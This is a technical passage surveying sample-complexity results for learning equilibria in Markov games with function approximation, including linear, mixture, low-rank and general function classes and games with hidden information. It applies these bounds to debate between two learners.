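The vector in brackets does not depend on $s$, $a$ or $b$, so the backup is linear in $\phi$ for any $V$, including the equilibrium value of an incorrect candidate's payoff matrices or the value of a flawed policy against its worst opponent. Linear functions of $\phi$ therefore satisfy completeness and both halves of two-player realizability exactly. Xie and colleagues also bound the lengths of the weight vectors, so repeated backups cannot make them grow without limit.

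The assumption rules out the one-feature class from the previous section's two-topic game, which gave the topics the features 3 and 4. If transitions were linear in that feature, every next state would be 4/3 times as likely after the second topic as after the first, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Topics that lead to different states need at least two features, and with two features a linear function can take any pair of values on the two topics, including the problematic $(3/4,6/7)$.

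Assuming linear rewards and transitions is strictly stronger than assuming linear value functions. Xie and colleagues suspect that efficient learning requires the stronger assumption, given a hardness result for single agents whose value functions are only nearly linear.

### Upper and lower estimates

Their algorithm, Optimistic Minimax Value Iteration, controls both players and keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every value. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it uses all past visits to that step to fit a linear function of the features to the observed reward plus the upper estimate of the next state's value. The fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. A second regression does the same with the lower estimates.

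The learner then moves the two estimates apart where it has little data. Let $\Lambda$ be the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over all past visits to step $h$. The learner adds an exploration bonus of

$$\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$$

to the upper estimate and subtracts the same amount from the lower one, with $\beta$ of order $dH$. In a table, where each state and pair of moves has a feature of its own, the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ visits. With shared features it can be small even for moves that nobody has tried. If the learner has seen the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ 99 times each, $\Lambda$ is 100 times the identity. A new pair of moves with features $(0.6,0.8)$ then gets a bonus of $\beta/10$, just as if the learner had already tried it 99 times.

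At each state, the two estimates form two payoff matrices. The learner computes a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over both players' moves, in which Alice tries to make the upper payoff high and Bob tries to make the lower payoff low. The expected payoffs under this distribution become the state's upper and lower values, which the learner uses in the regressions for one step earlier. The players then draw their moves for an episode from these distributions, and the learner adds the new data to its record. It needs to compute equilibria only at states it has encountered.

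### Why the equilibrium is a correlated one

It might seem simpler to let each player follow one matrix alone. Alice would play the strategy with the best guarantee under the upper matrix, and Bob the strategy with the best guarantee under the lower one. A small invented example shows what goes wrong. The entries are Alice's payoffs, with a range where the estimates differ:

| | Bob answers the claim | Bob changes the subject |
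|---|---|---|
| Alice repeats her claim | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Alice cites a new source | 0.2 | 0 to 1 |

Under the upper matrix, Alice can guarantee 0.5 by repeating her claim. Under the lower matrix, Bob does better by changing the subject, whatever Alice does. The learner would conclude that the state's value is between 0.4 and 0.5. But Alice might really earn 1 by using the new source when Bob changes the subject, in which case Bob's strategy is exploitable by far more than the gap of 0.1.

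The only coarse correlated equilibrium of these two matrices has Bob change the subject and Alice cite the new source. The learner then reports a range of 0 to 1, and the episode provides data on the uncertain cell. In any coarse correlated equilibrium, Alice cannot gain by committing to one fixed move, so the upper value is at least what she could earn by best responding to Bob's part of the distribution. By the same reasoning, Bob's best response to Alice's part cannot push her payoff below the lower value, so the difference between the two values bounds exploitability.

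A Nash equilibrium of the two matrices would also have this property, but because the matrices differ, the game is not zero-sum, and computing a Nash equilibrium of such a game is intractable in general. A coarse correlated equilibrium can be computed with a linear program. However, a tiny change in the matrices can shift its payoff by as much as 1, which breaks the usual statistical argument. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding the estimates to a finite grid before solving. An equilibrium of the rounded game is still nearly an equilibrium of the original.

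### How much play this takes

Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the total exploitability of the players' strategies is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $T=KH$ is the total number of timesteps. Xie and colleagues call this sum the total duality gap, and later papers often call it regret. It compares each player's strategy in an episode with a best response to the opponent's strategy in that episode. The players draw their moves jointly during training, but the theorem evaluates each player's marginal distribution as an independent strategy.

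Dividing by $K$ gives an epsilon-Nash equilibrium after about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With 100 features, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $10^{12}$ episodes before constants. The learner can return the pair of strategies from the episode in which the upper and lower values of the initial state were closest, without averaging its strategies across episodes. The difference between those two values, plus a term that shrinks like $1/K$, is an upper bound on how exploitable the pair is. This bound is valid only if the game is linear in the features.

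Xie and colleagues also study the case where the learner controls only Alice and faces an arbitrary opponent. Her regret, measured against the value of the game, is of the same order. They leave open how to match the best fixed strategy in hindsight, which would require exploiting weak opponents.

### Mixtures of known models

Chen, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games*, place the unknown weights elsewhere. In their model, the learner knows the rewards and has $d$ known transition models $p_1,\dots,p_d$. The true transition is a mixture of them with unknown weights:

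$$P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^d\theta_{h,i}\,p_i(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

Neither kind of game includes the other. Chen and colleagues give an example whose states are whole numbers, where each step raises the state by a Poisson-distributed amount with mean $a+b$. A single known model describes this game completely. But the possible means give infinitely many distributions, and no finite set of features can produce them all by linear combination.

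Their algorithm, Nash-UCRL, again combines upper and lower estimates with a coarse correlated equilibrium. Its total exploitability is at most of order $dH\sqrt T$, with $T$ again counting timesteps, and Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order up to logarithms. They argue that the lower bound also applies to linear games. If so, the bound of Xie and colleagues is too high by at most a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$. With 100 features and 10 steps, this is a factor of 32 in total exploitability and 1,000 in the number of episodes. (Methods for general function classes improve the dependence on $d$.)

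### When the learner must find the features

Both models assume that the learner is given the right features or component models. In a low-rank Markov game, transitions have the same form as in a linear game, but the learner knows only a class of candidate feature maps that contains the true one. *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games* (Ni, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that learn the features and the equilibrium together, for any number of players and payoffs that need not sum to zero.

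To collect data for a given step, the players follow their latest strategies up to that step and then move uniformly at random. The learner fits the feature map and the transition weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the candidate model under which the recorded transitions were most probable. It then adds an exploration bonus based on the fitted features to every player's reward and computes an equilibrium of the fitted game with these rewards.

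This takes about $H^6d^4A^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, times the squared logarithm of the number of candidate models, where $A$ is the number of joint moves. Learning the features thus multiplies the bound for known features by at least $H^2dA^2$. The factor $A^2$ is the worst for large games, since the bound for known features does not depend on the number of moves. The theorem also assumes subroutines that find the most likely model and solve the fitted game.

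Predicting the whole next state is hard when states are images or other rich observations. A second version of the algorithm needs only a class of feature maps, but it is limited to block games, in which every observation reveals one of a small number of latent states. Its bound grows with $A^3$. Ni and colleagues ran a neural version on random two-player block games with three latent states and three moves per player. In three games of ten steps, mean exploitability was between 0.006 and 0.078, compared with 0.032 to 0.273 for a standard deep reinforcement learning baseline. They measured exploitability by training an opponent against the fixed strategy, so the true figures could be higher.

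### Separate features for each player

Describing joint moves takes many features when there are many players. In a tabular game with $S$ states and ten players who have ten moves each, there are $10^{10}S$ features for joint moves but only $10S$ for one player's own moves. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) therefore gives each player $i$ her own feature map $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ and assumes that her expected rewards and transitions are linear in $\phi_i$ after averaging over the other players' moves.

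The weights in this linear relation depend on the other players' strategies, so they change as the others learn, and old data become misleading. Cui and colleagues address this with policy replay, in which the learner stores old strategies instead of old data and replays them in every episode to collect a fresh data set. Because the learner controls all the players, it can also keep the others' strategies fixed and sample repeatedly until it has a good estimate for every move. Each player can then use a simple no-regret method designed for full feedback.

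For $m$ players, this finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium with about $m^4H^{10}d^4/\varepsilon^4$ samples, where $d$ is now the largest number of features any single player has. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) proposed a similar model at the same time. According to Cui and colleagues, its bound grows more slowly with $d$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$, but it also grows with the number of available moves, because players choose the last move of each sample uniformly at random. The two papers also make different assumptions, so neither result implies the other.

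In a two-player zero-sum game, a coarse correlated equilibrium is enough, because the cancellation in the regret argument turns it into a bound on the exploitability of the players' separate strategies. Using separate features for each player brings only a modest gain for debate. It reduces a table from $SAB$ entries to $S\max(A,B)$ if both sides write at once, but there is no $AB$ factor to remove if they take turns, because only one side moves at a time.

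### Robust games and imitation

Two papers from 2026 build on player-specific features. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) allows the transitions during deployment to differ from those in training. Each player evaluates a strategy by its worst-case payoff when an adversary may shift a limited amount of probability from some next states to others. Only the game without these shifts has to be linear.

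If the learner has a simulator that returns a next state for any state and choice of moves, about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples are enough to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of the robust game. This number is enough even with infinitely many states, because for each player the learner samples from at most $d(d+1)/2$ state-move pairs (5,050 for 100 features), chosen so that their features cover every direction well.

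Gai and Shi prove a regret of order $dAH^2\sqrt T$ for a learner without a simulator, where $A$ is the largest number of moves any player has and $T$ is the number of episodes. Regret is measured against each player's best robust response to the others' current strategies. The learner needs unusual access, since it must also be able to play in an environment that responds adversarially to value estimates it supplies. They cite an earlier proof that a learner who sees only the undisturbed game generally cannot achieve sublinear regret. The cancellation above also does not convert their equilibria into Nash equilibria, because each player considers her own worst case and the robust payoffs therefore need not sum to zero even when the original payoffs do.

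Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, ask whether players can learn an equilibrium by copying experts who already play one. The usual method, behaviour cloning, fits a policy to the experts' recorded moves. The recorded games must again cover deviations, which in a tabular game means covering every state into which a best-responding opponent could steer play. In a linear game, it is enough for the expert data to cover the directions of the average features that the deviating opponent produces. Learning then takes on the order of $H^5C^2d/\varepsilon^2$ recorded games, ignoring logarithms and a bound on the weights, where $C$ measures how poorly the data cover those directions.

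Coarser features make $C$ smaller, so the best features are the coarsest ones with which the game is still linear. If every state and move had the same feature, $C$ would take its lowest value of 1, but the game would be linear only if the next state never depended on what the players did.

The bound does not depend on $C$ if the expert will answer questions about any state. In this interactive method, one player follows the expert while the other explores, with the exploration bonus as its only reward. The learner records the expert's replies and then clones them. This takes about $H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ queries, again ignoring the weight bound.

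Viano and colleagues test both methods in a two-player race on a three-by-three grid, which has 72 states. Behaviour cloning fitted the expert data perfectly with either 288 tabular features or 80 features based on similarities between states, but it stayed exploitable. With 262 features from a linear network, its exploitability fell to zero. So a small number of features doesn't guarantee good coverage. The interactive method succeeded with both the tabular features and the 80 similarity features, and was faster with the similarity features.

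They also built a neural version for Connect Four, which the first player can always win with perfect play. Playing first against an approximate best response, it won 21% of games, while behaviour cloning won none. This is a clear improvement, but the strategy is still highly exploitable. For debate, the results suggest that a model trained on transcripts of excellent debaters would not learn to answer arguments that those debaters never face. The interactive remedy requires an expert who can respond well to any transcript, and no such expert exists for debate.

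### When the state is a transcript

In a debate, each pair of a transcript and a message leads to a different next transcript with probability 1. For $N$ such pairs, the matrix of transition probabilities, with one row per pair and one column per resulting transcript, is therefore the identity, which has rank $N$. In a linear game, this matrix is also the product of an $N\times d$ matrix of features and a $d\times N$ matrix of weights, so its rank is at most $d$. Hence $d\ge N$, and a linear transition model for full transcripts is no smaller than a table. An opening message of 100 tokens already requires at least $10^{470}$ features. The same bound holds for low-rank games, since the argument does not depend on whether the learner knows the features.

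Linear structure could still hold for a summary of the transcript. In a debate about ten claims, for example, each message might attack or defend one claim, and the judge's decision might depend only on which claims still stand. There would then be 1,024 possible summaries and 20 kinds of message. If the next summary depends only on the current one and the kind of message, 20,480 features are enough, one for each pair, regardless of how many ways a message can be worded. Real debates may not have such a simple summary.

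Even in this ideal case, the bound of Xie and colleagues is poor. With 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about $9\times10^{18}$ debates, more than the imaginary laboratory of the first section could run in a century. Cui and colleagues list a bound of $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ for an earlier tabular algorithm. For the same summaries, that bound is about $2\times10^{11}$ debates. Because the linear bound grows with $d^3$, it is useful only when there are far fewer features than table entries.

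The mixture model suits debate better. One can treat the verdict as a final transition to a state where Alice has won or one where Bob has won, each with a known reward. The learner already knows all earlier transitions. If the judge's probability of siding with Alice is an unknown mixture of $d$ known judge models, the debate is exactly a linear mixture game, even when the states are full transcripts. The bound of Chen and colleagues is then $d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ debates, or $10^7$ with 10 judge models, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$. However, a real judge may not be close to a mixture of judges that someone has already modelled.

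The number of available moves limits these methods further. The table shows the factor by which this number multiplies the amount of data in each bound, first when a move is one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 and then when it is a 100-token message. These factors are for debaters who take turns.

| Result | Factor from $A$ moves | One token | One message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, known features | None | 1 | 1 |
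| Cui and colleagues; Viano and colleagues | $\log A$ | 11 | 1,080 |
| Ni and colleagues, learned features | $A^2$ | $2.5\times10^9$ | $10^{940}$ |
| Gai and Shi, without a simulator | $A^2$ | $2.5\times10^9$ | $10^{940}$ |

The first two rows look manageable even when each move is a whole message, but they give only the amount of data needed, not the computing time. Xie and colleagues' algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of moves, because at each state it solves a game with a row for every move Alice has and a column for every move Bob has. When the players take turns, this reduces to finding the best move for whoever is speaking, which with whole messages is again a search over $10^{470}$ candidates. Treating each token as a move avoids that search but lengthens an exchange of two messages from 2 steps to 200, which raises the factor $H^4$ in the number of episodes from 16 to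 1.6 billion.

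## Theorems for Markov games with general function classes

Linear games satisfy completeness because their transitions are linear. In *The Power of Exploiter*, Jin, Liu and Yu instead assume realizability and completeness, and allow any function class that satisfies both. Their algorithm, GOLF_with_Exploiter, extends the single-agent method GOLF to zero-sum Markov games. The number of episodes it needs to find a near-equilibrium strategy depends on the function class and the length of the game, but not on the number of states.

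### A main player and an exploiter

The learner controls both players. Alice is the main player, whose strategy should end up safe against any opponent, and Bob is the exploiter, who looks for its weaknesses. Before each episode, the learner uses the record of all past play to discard candidate value functions. For a candidate $f$ and a step $h$, it adds up the squared errors of $f$'s forecasts over the recorded visits to that step:

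$$L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})=\sum\bigl(f_h(s,a,b)-r-V_{f,h+1}(s')\bigr)^2.$$

Here $r$ is the reward that followed, $s'$ is the next state, and $V_{f,h+1}(s')$ is the equilibrium value that $f$ implies for it. The candidate survives if, at every step,

$$L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})\le\min_{g\in\mathcal G_h}L_h(g,f_{h+1})+\beta.$$

The minimum over the helper class $\mathcal G$ removes the variance of the next state's value, as in the single-agent case. The slack $\beta$ is on the order of $\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|)$, plus smaller logarithmic terms, which is large enough to keep the true equilibrium value function in the confidence set with high probability.

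The learner picks the remaining function with the highest estimated value for Alice at the start of the game, and Alice plays the equilibrium strategy $\mu$ of its payoff matrices. This estimate $\overline V$ is at least the value of the game because the true function is among the remaining functions.

The learner then fixes $\mu$ and uses the same record to test how well each candidate describes play between $\mu$ and the worst opponent for $\mu$, with $V_f^{\mu}$ replacing $V_f$ in the formula. From the candidates that pass, it picks the one that is worst for Alice, and Bob plays the best reply to $\mu$ according to that candidate. The resulting estimate $\underline V$ is at most what $\mu$ guarantees.

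Alice and Bob now play one episode with these strategies, and the learner adds it to the record. Once $\overline V-\underline V$ falls below a threshold, the learner stops and returns $\mu$. To get a strategy for Bob, the learner runs the algorithm again with the roles reversed.

Jin and colleagues took the idea of an exploiter from AlphaStar, a system that reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II. Their exploiter needs no practice games, because the learner computes Bob's reply from data it already has.

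### Why earlier methods needed optimistic closure

Earlier algorithms, including that of Xie and colleagues for linear games, treat the players symmetrically. In each state, these algorithms look for a pair of strategies and two plausible functions, an upper and a lower one. The pair's value under the upper function must be at least as high as the value of any deviation by Alice under any plausible function, and its value under the lower function must be no higher than the value of any deviation by Bob under any plausible function. Under optimistic closure, the highest and lowest plausible values for each pair of moves give two such functions, and a coarse correlated equilibrium of the two resulting matrices gives the strategies.

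Without optimistic closure, there may be no such pair. In the rock-paper-scissors example of Jin and colleagues, every plausible matrix except the true one either raises one of Alice's wins to 1.1 or lowers one of her losses to −1.1. If Alice's strategy in the pair mixes two moves, the upper function must give both the same expected payoff. But it raises the payoff of at most one of them, and another plausible matrix raises the payoff of the other, so Alice could do better by playing that other move alone. A short calculation rules out the case where Bob never plays the move that this one beats. Alice's strategy must therefore be a single move, and by symmetry so must Bob's. But no two single moves in rock-paper-scissors are best replies to each other.

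GOLF_with_Exploiter avoids the problem because the players choose in turn. Suppose the learner picks the matrix in which rock earns Alice 1.1 against scissors. The value of this matrix is 1/93, and its equilibrium strategy plays rock, scissors and paper with probabilities 30/93, 31/93 and 32/93. The worst plausible matrix for this strategy is the one in which paper loses 1.1 to scissors, so Bob plays scissors and the lower estimate is −5.2/93. Alice's strategy therefore falls short of the game's value by at most 6.2/93, or about 0.07, while the true shortfall is about 0.02. With probability 2/3, Alice plays rock or paper against Bob's scissors, and the payoff contradicts one of the two matrices the learner used.

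### The multi-agent Bellman-Eluder dimension

The same thing happens in longer games. The gap $\overline V-\underline V$ is at most the two chosen functions' average Bellman errors in the situations Alice and Bob will encounter in the next episode, summed over the steps of the game. A wide gap therefore means that the next episode is likely to provide evidence against at least one of these functions. The multi-agent Bellman-Eluder dimension limits how often this can happen.

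The definition starts from all the Bellman errors that candidates can make at step $h$ against a fixed strategy for Alice:

$$\mathcal E_h=\{f_h-\mathcal T_h^{\mu_g}f_{h+1}:\ f,g\in\mathcal F\}.$$

Let $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_n$ be distributions over situations, where a situation consists of a state and a pair of moves. A further distribution $\rho$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of them if some error function $e$ in $\mathcal E_h$ satisfies

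$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(\mathbb E_{\rho_i}[e]\bigr)^2}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad\bigl|\mathbb E_{\rho}[e]\bigr|>\varepsilon.$$

Like the ordinary Eluder dimension, this one is based on the length of the longest sequence in which each distribution is independent of all those before it, at some common error level of at least $\varepsilon$. At each step, Jin and colleagues compute this length for single situations and for the distributions that a main player and her exploiter can produce, and keep the smaller number. They then take the largest of these numbers over all steps.

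A table has dimension at most its number of entries, up to a logarithmic factor. A linear class with $d$ features has dimension at most about $d$ if it contains the backup of every function in it, even when the game's transitions are not linear. For kernel methods, which may use infinitely many features, the bound is an "effective dimension", the number of directions that matter at accuracy $\varepsilon$.

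In games with rich observations, states fall into $m$ groups unknown to the learner, and states in the same group behave identically. Surprisingly, a variant of the dimension is then at most about $m$ for any function class, even neural networks whose ordinary Eluder dimension is extremely large. To use this variant, the players must move uniformly at random at the step they are exploring, which multiplies the amount of data needed by the number of pairs of moves. Debates don't qualify, because states in the same group must lead to the same next states, and two different transcripts never do.

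### What the theorem costs

Suppose that realizability and completeness hold exactly and that an episode pays at most 1 in total. Alice's regret in one episode is the gap between the value of the game and what her current strategy guarantees against a best-responding opponent. Over $K$ episodes, the main theorem bounds her total regret by a constant times

$$H\sqrt{d\,\beta K},$$

where $d$ is the Bellman-Eluder dimension. Dividing by $K$ and requiring the result to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives about $H^2d\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For a linear class, the logarithm of the covering number is itself about $d$, so the bound becomes $H^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

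For the previous section's example with 100 features and 10 steps, this is $10^8$ episodes, compared with $10^{12}$ for the algorithm of Xie and colleagues. A factor of 100 comes from the weaker dependence on $d$. The other factor of 100 comes from limiting the total reward of an episode to 1, rather than the reward of each step. That limit suits debate, where the only reward is the verdict.

With $d=1{,}000$, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is $10^{10}$ episodes before constants and logarithms. A system that completed 1,000 games every second would need about four months to play them. The bound is this large even though it doesn't depend on the number of states, and would be the same for a thousand states as for $10^{940}$. It is larger still for neural networks. For the billion-weight network considered earlier, the logarithm of the class size is about 11 billion, so even a Bellman-Eluder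 dimension of 1 would give about $10^{14}$ episodes.

The theorem does not require linear transitions, which is an advantage for debate because full transcripts cannot have them without as many features as a table has entries. In the previous section's idealised debate about ten claims, the backup of any linear function of the 20,480 features is also linear in those features, even if the states are full transcripts. The bound is then about $4\times10^{12}$ debates, which is far fewer than for the linear algorithm but about 20 times as many as for a table of the summaries. A learner that knows these features could use that table instead.

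### Other algorithms with similar guarantees

Huang, Lee, Wang and Yang obtained a comparable result at about the same time in *Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*. Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022) write in *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* that this result relies on the same realizability and completeness assumptions and gives the two players similarly unequal roles.

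Wei Xiong and colleagues keep this structure but replace the optimistic choice with a random one. Their learner starts with a prior over the function class that gives more weight to functions that predict a high value for Alice. It lowers the probability of functions with large Bellman errors on past data, samples a function from the resulting distribution, and has Alice play that function's equilibrium strategy. A second agent, called the booster, then chooses Bob's strategy in response to Alice's.

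The motivation comes from experiments on bandits and single-agent problems, where optimistic algorithms often explored more than typical instances required and random sampling did better. For Markov games, the sampling algorithm's regret over $T$ episodes, measured as above, is of order $\sqrt T$ if the multi-agent decoupling coefficient is small. This coefficient limits how badly a function that fits past data can mispredict what comes next.

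Both methods are restricted to two players with opposed interests. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL*, allow any number of players and payoffs that need not sum to zero. Their algorithm, MAMEX, treats an entire policy as one move in a huge matrix game. A policy here is a complete plan for every state, and a pure joint policy $\pi$ assigns one to each player. For every such $\pi$, the learner estimates the payoff of each player $i$ optimistically:

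$$\overline V_i(\pi)=\max_{f}\bigl\{V_{i,f}(\pi)-\eta\,L_i(f,\pi)\bigr\}.$$

The first term is the payoff that $f$ predicts, and the second is a penalty for disagreeing with past data. A solver computes an equilibrium of the matrix game with these payoffs, and the players carry out a joint policy drawn from it. Depending on the solver, this yields a Nash equilibrium, a coarse correlated equilibrium or a correlated equilibrium. (In a correlated equilibrium, players cannot gain even if they may deviate after learning which policy they have drawn.)

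Nuoya Xiong and colleagues argue that MAMEX is easier to implement than its predecessors because each estimate requires only a maximisation without data-dependent constraints. However, the number of estimates can be very large. If two players each have two moves in each of 20 states, each player has about a million deterministic policies, so the learner must solve about $10^{12}$ maximisation problems per player before every episode.

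When MAMEX learns value functions, the amount of data it needs also depends on the number of policies, because its regret bound contains the logarithm of the number of pure joint policies. If every deterministic policy is allowed, this logarithm is proportional to the number of states, so function approximation loses its advantage over a table. Limiting the players to a parametric family of policies with $d_\pi$ parameters reduces the logarithm to about $d_\pi$ per player, but the result is then an equilibrium only against deviations within that family. When MAMEX learns a transition model, the bound depends on the size of the model class instead.

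In October 2026, Zhou and Wei combined an exploiter with protection against transitions that change after training. Their learner estimates how bad the next state could be if an adversary shifted the transition probabilities by a limited amount, and uses this worst case in every backup. In most episodes it plays its current pair of strategies, but with small probability $p$ one side instead plays a best response computed from the fitted game.

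Zhou and Wei's theorem for general classes assumes that the data cover the situations that worst-case transitions would produce and that the statistical errors stay within certain limits. They establish such limits only for more structured classes. In the linear case, regret against the robust value of the game grows like $\sqrt K$ if the data already cover all relevant directions, and like $K^{2/3}$ if coverage comes only from the best responses.

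Zhou and Wei also ran a small experiment that supports using an exploiter. They trained on linear mixture games with eight features for 5,000 episodes, using ten random seeds. Without the exploiter, the learner earned a higher return at deployment (0.288 compared with 0.239), but a proxy for its distance from equilibrium was also higher (0.064 compared with 0.007). The evidence is weak because the spread between seeds was as large as the 0.064 value.

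| Method | What the function class must contain | What the learner obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Equilibrium values, and the value of every induced strategy against its worst opponent; all backups in a helper class | A strategy for one player that is nearly optimal against any opponent |
| Wei Xiong and colleagues | The same values, and all backups in the class itself | Strategies for one player that are, on average, nearly optimal against any opponent |
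| Nuoya Xiong and colleagues, learning values | The value and the backups of every pure joint policy | A Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium for any number of players |
| Zhou and Wei | All worst-case backups, or close approximations | Strategy pairs whose average payoff does not fall far below the robust value of the game |

### What any learner must pay

The theorems above give amounts of data that are enough, but they do not establish how much is necessary. Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, derive both upper and lower bounds from one quantity, the multi-agent decision-estimation coefficient. They assume a class $\mathcal M$ of models that contains the true game. For a model $M$ and joint strategy $\pi$, let $h^M(\pi)$ be the total that the players could gain by deviating separately. In a two-player zero-sum game this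 is exploitability. The coefficient at scale $\gamma$, relative to a reference model $\overline M$, is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\overline M)=\inf_{p,q}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\bigl[h^M(\pi)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{\pi\sim q}\bigl[D^2(M(\pi),\overline M(\pi))\bigr]\le\gamma^2.$$

Here $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is small when two models produce observations that are hard to tell apart. The learner chooses a distribution $q$ over strategies to explore with and a distribution $p$ from which to draw its final answer. An adversary then chooses the model under which $p$ is most exploitable, from among the models that exploration with $q$ can barely distinguish from the reference model. The coefficient of the class is the largest value over reference models.

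After $T$ rounds, the best achievable exploitability is at most about the coefficient at scale $\gamma=\sqrt{\log|\mathcal M|/T}$. For a fixed number of players, it is at least about the coefficient at the scale where $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma=\gamma^2T$. Foster and colleagues illustrate the gap with matrix games in which Alice has $A$ moves, Bob has $B$, and the goal is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The coefficient for these games is about $\gamma\sqrt{A+B}$. To reach exploitability $\varepsilon$, the lower bound gives $(A+B)/\varepsilon$ rounds and a refined upper bound gives $(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$, which is correct for this example up to logarithmic factors. With 100 moves each and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bounds are 20,000 and 2 million rounds.

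The gap is never much worse than quadratic, but no similar measure that depends only on rewards and distances between models can close it. Foster and colleagues construct two classes of zero-sum games with the same reward functions and the same distances between corresponding models. About $1/\varepsilon$ rounds are enough to find an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in one class, but any algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the other. Any such measure has the same value for both classes.

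For a single agent, who sees the reward she is trying to maximise, the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithms and the $\log|\mathcal M|$ term. Games differ because the learner tries to minimise exploitability, which depends on what the players would have earned by deviating, and no single episode reveals this. Foster and colleagues prove that learning an equilibrium is equivalent to a single-agent problem with hidden rewards.

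The $\log|\mathcal M|$ term can also be misleadingly small. For example, a judge might side with Alice only if she sends one particular 100-token message, which could be any of the $10^{470}$ possible messages. The logarithm of the number of such judges is only about 1,080, but Alice can do little better than try the messages one by one. The decision-estimation coefficient stays large until exploration has covered a substantial share of the messages, and the Bellman-Eluder dimension is also enormous. A bound on the size of the class is therefore useful only with a limit on how hard the class is to explore.

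### Computing time

The main objection to these algorithms is that nobody knows how to run them on a large function class. GOLF_with_Exploiter has to find the most optimistic function consistent with the data, and then the most pessimistic one for the exploiter. Gradient training can find a network that fits the data well, but it isn't guaranteed to find the one that predicts the highest value among those that fit best. If the search misses that network, $\overline V$ may fall below the true value of the game, and a small gap between $\overline V$ and $\underline V$ no longer proves anything.

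Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is sample-efficient but not computationally efficient. They leave computational efficiency for future work, noting that it was still an open problem for general function classes even with a single agent. Wei Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that drawing functions from their posterior distribution is not computationally efficient. MAMEX searches over functions without constraints, but it has to find an equilibrium over all policies.

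Algorithms that are efficient in both respects, such as the method of Xie and colleagues for linear games, rely on more structure. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* gives an efficient algorithm for linear function classes that are Bellman complete, even when the transitions are not linear, provided that each move leads to a fixed next state, as it does in debate. But the algorithm is for a single agent, and in debate each backup would also have to account for Bob's best reply.

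## Theorems for games with hidden information

The algorithms for Markov games work backwards from the end of play, computing each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. This procedure does not work when players have private information, because the value of an information set depends on the opponent's strategy.

### Values that change with the opponent

A game with a single bet shows the problem. Chance gives Alice a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, and Bob can't see which. She always bets with a strong hand. With a weak hand she either bluffs by betting or gives up, which costs her 1. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose 1, or call, in which case he loses 2 to a strong hand and wins 2 from a weak one. Suppose Alice bluffs with probability $q$ when her hand is weak. After a bet, her hand is strong with probability $1/(1+q)$, so calling is worth

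$$-2\cdot\frac{1}{1+q}+2\cdot\frac{q}{1+q}=-\frac{2(1-q)}{1+q}.$$

| Alice's bluffing probability | Chance of a strong hand after a bet | Value of calling | Value of folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |

Bob sees the same bet in every row, but the value of calling, which he is trying to learn, changes. Suppose Alice never bluffs for 1,000 hands and then always bluffs for another 1,000, while Bob calls every bet. In the first half he sees about 500 bets and loses 2 on each. In the second half he sees 1,000 bets and roughly breaks even. A regression on all this data estimates the value of calling as −2/3, which is wrong for both halves. In a Markov game, by contrast, old data stays valid, because what follows a given state and pair of moves does not depend on how often the players choose those moves.

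Even if Bob knew the exact equilibrium values, he could not work out from them how to play. In equilibrium Alice bluffs with probability 1/3, which makes calling and folding equally good for him. But his only safe mixture is to call with probability 2/3. If he always folds, Alice can bluff every time and win 1 per hand, compared with 1/3 in equilibrium. If he always calls, she can stop bluffing and win 1/2. A learner in a Markov game finds the right mixture by solving the payoff matrix of the current state. Bob has no such matrix at his information set, because Alice made her choice earlier and based it on a hand he cannot see.

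Tabular methods get around this with the weighting behind counterfactual values. For a fixed opponent strategy $\nu$, Fiegel and colleagues define the loss of move $a$ at information set $x$ as

$$\ell^\nu(x,a)=p^\nu(x)\,\bigl(1-r^\nu(x,a)\bigr),$$

where $p^\nu(x)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent lead there and $r^\nu(x,a)$ is the average reward for the move. A player's expected total loss is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by the probability that her own choices lead to that move. In the betting game, the weight is $(1+q)/2$ and the weighted value of calling is $q-1$. This is linear in $q$, so averaging it over many hands gives the correct value against Alice's average strategy. The unweighted value in the table is not linear.

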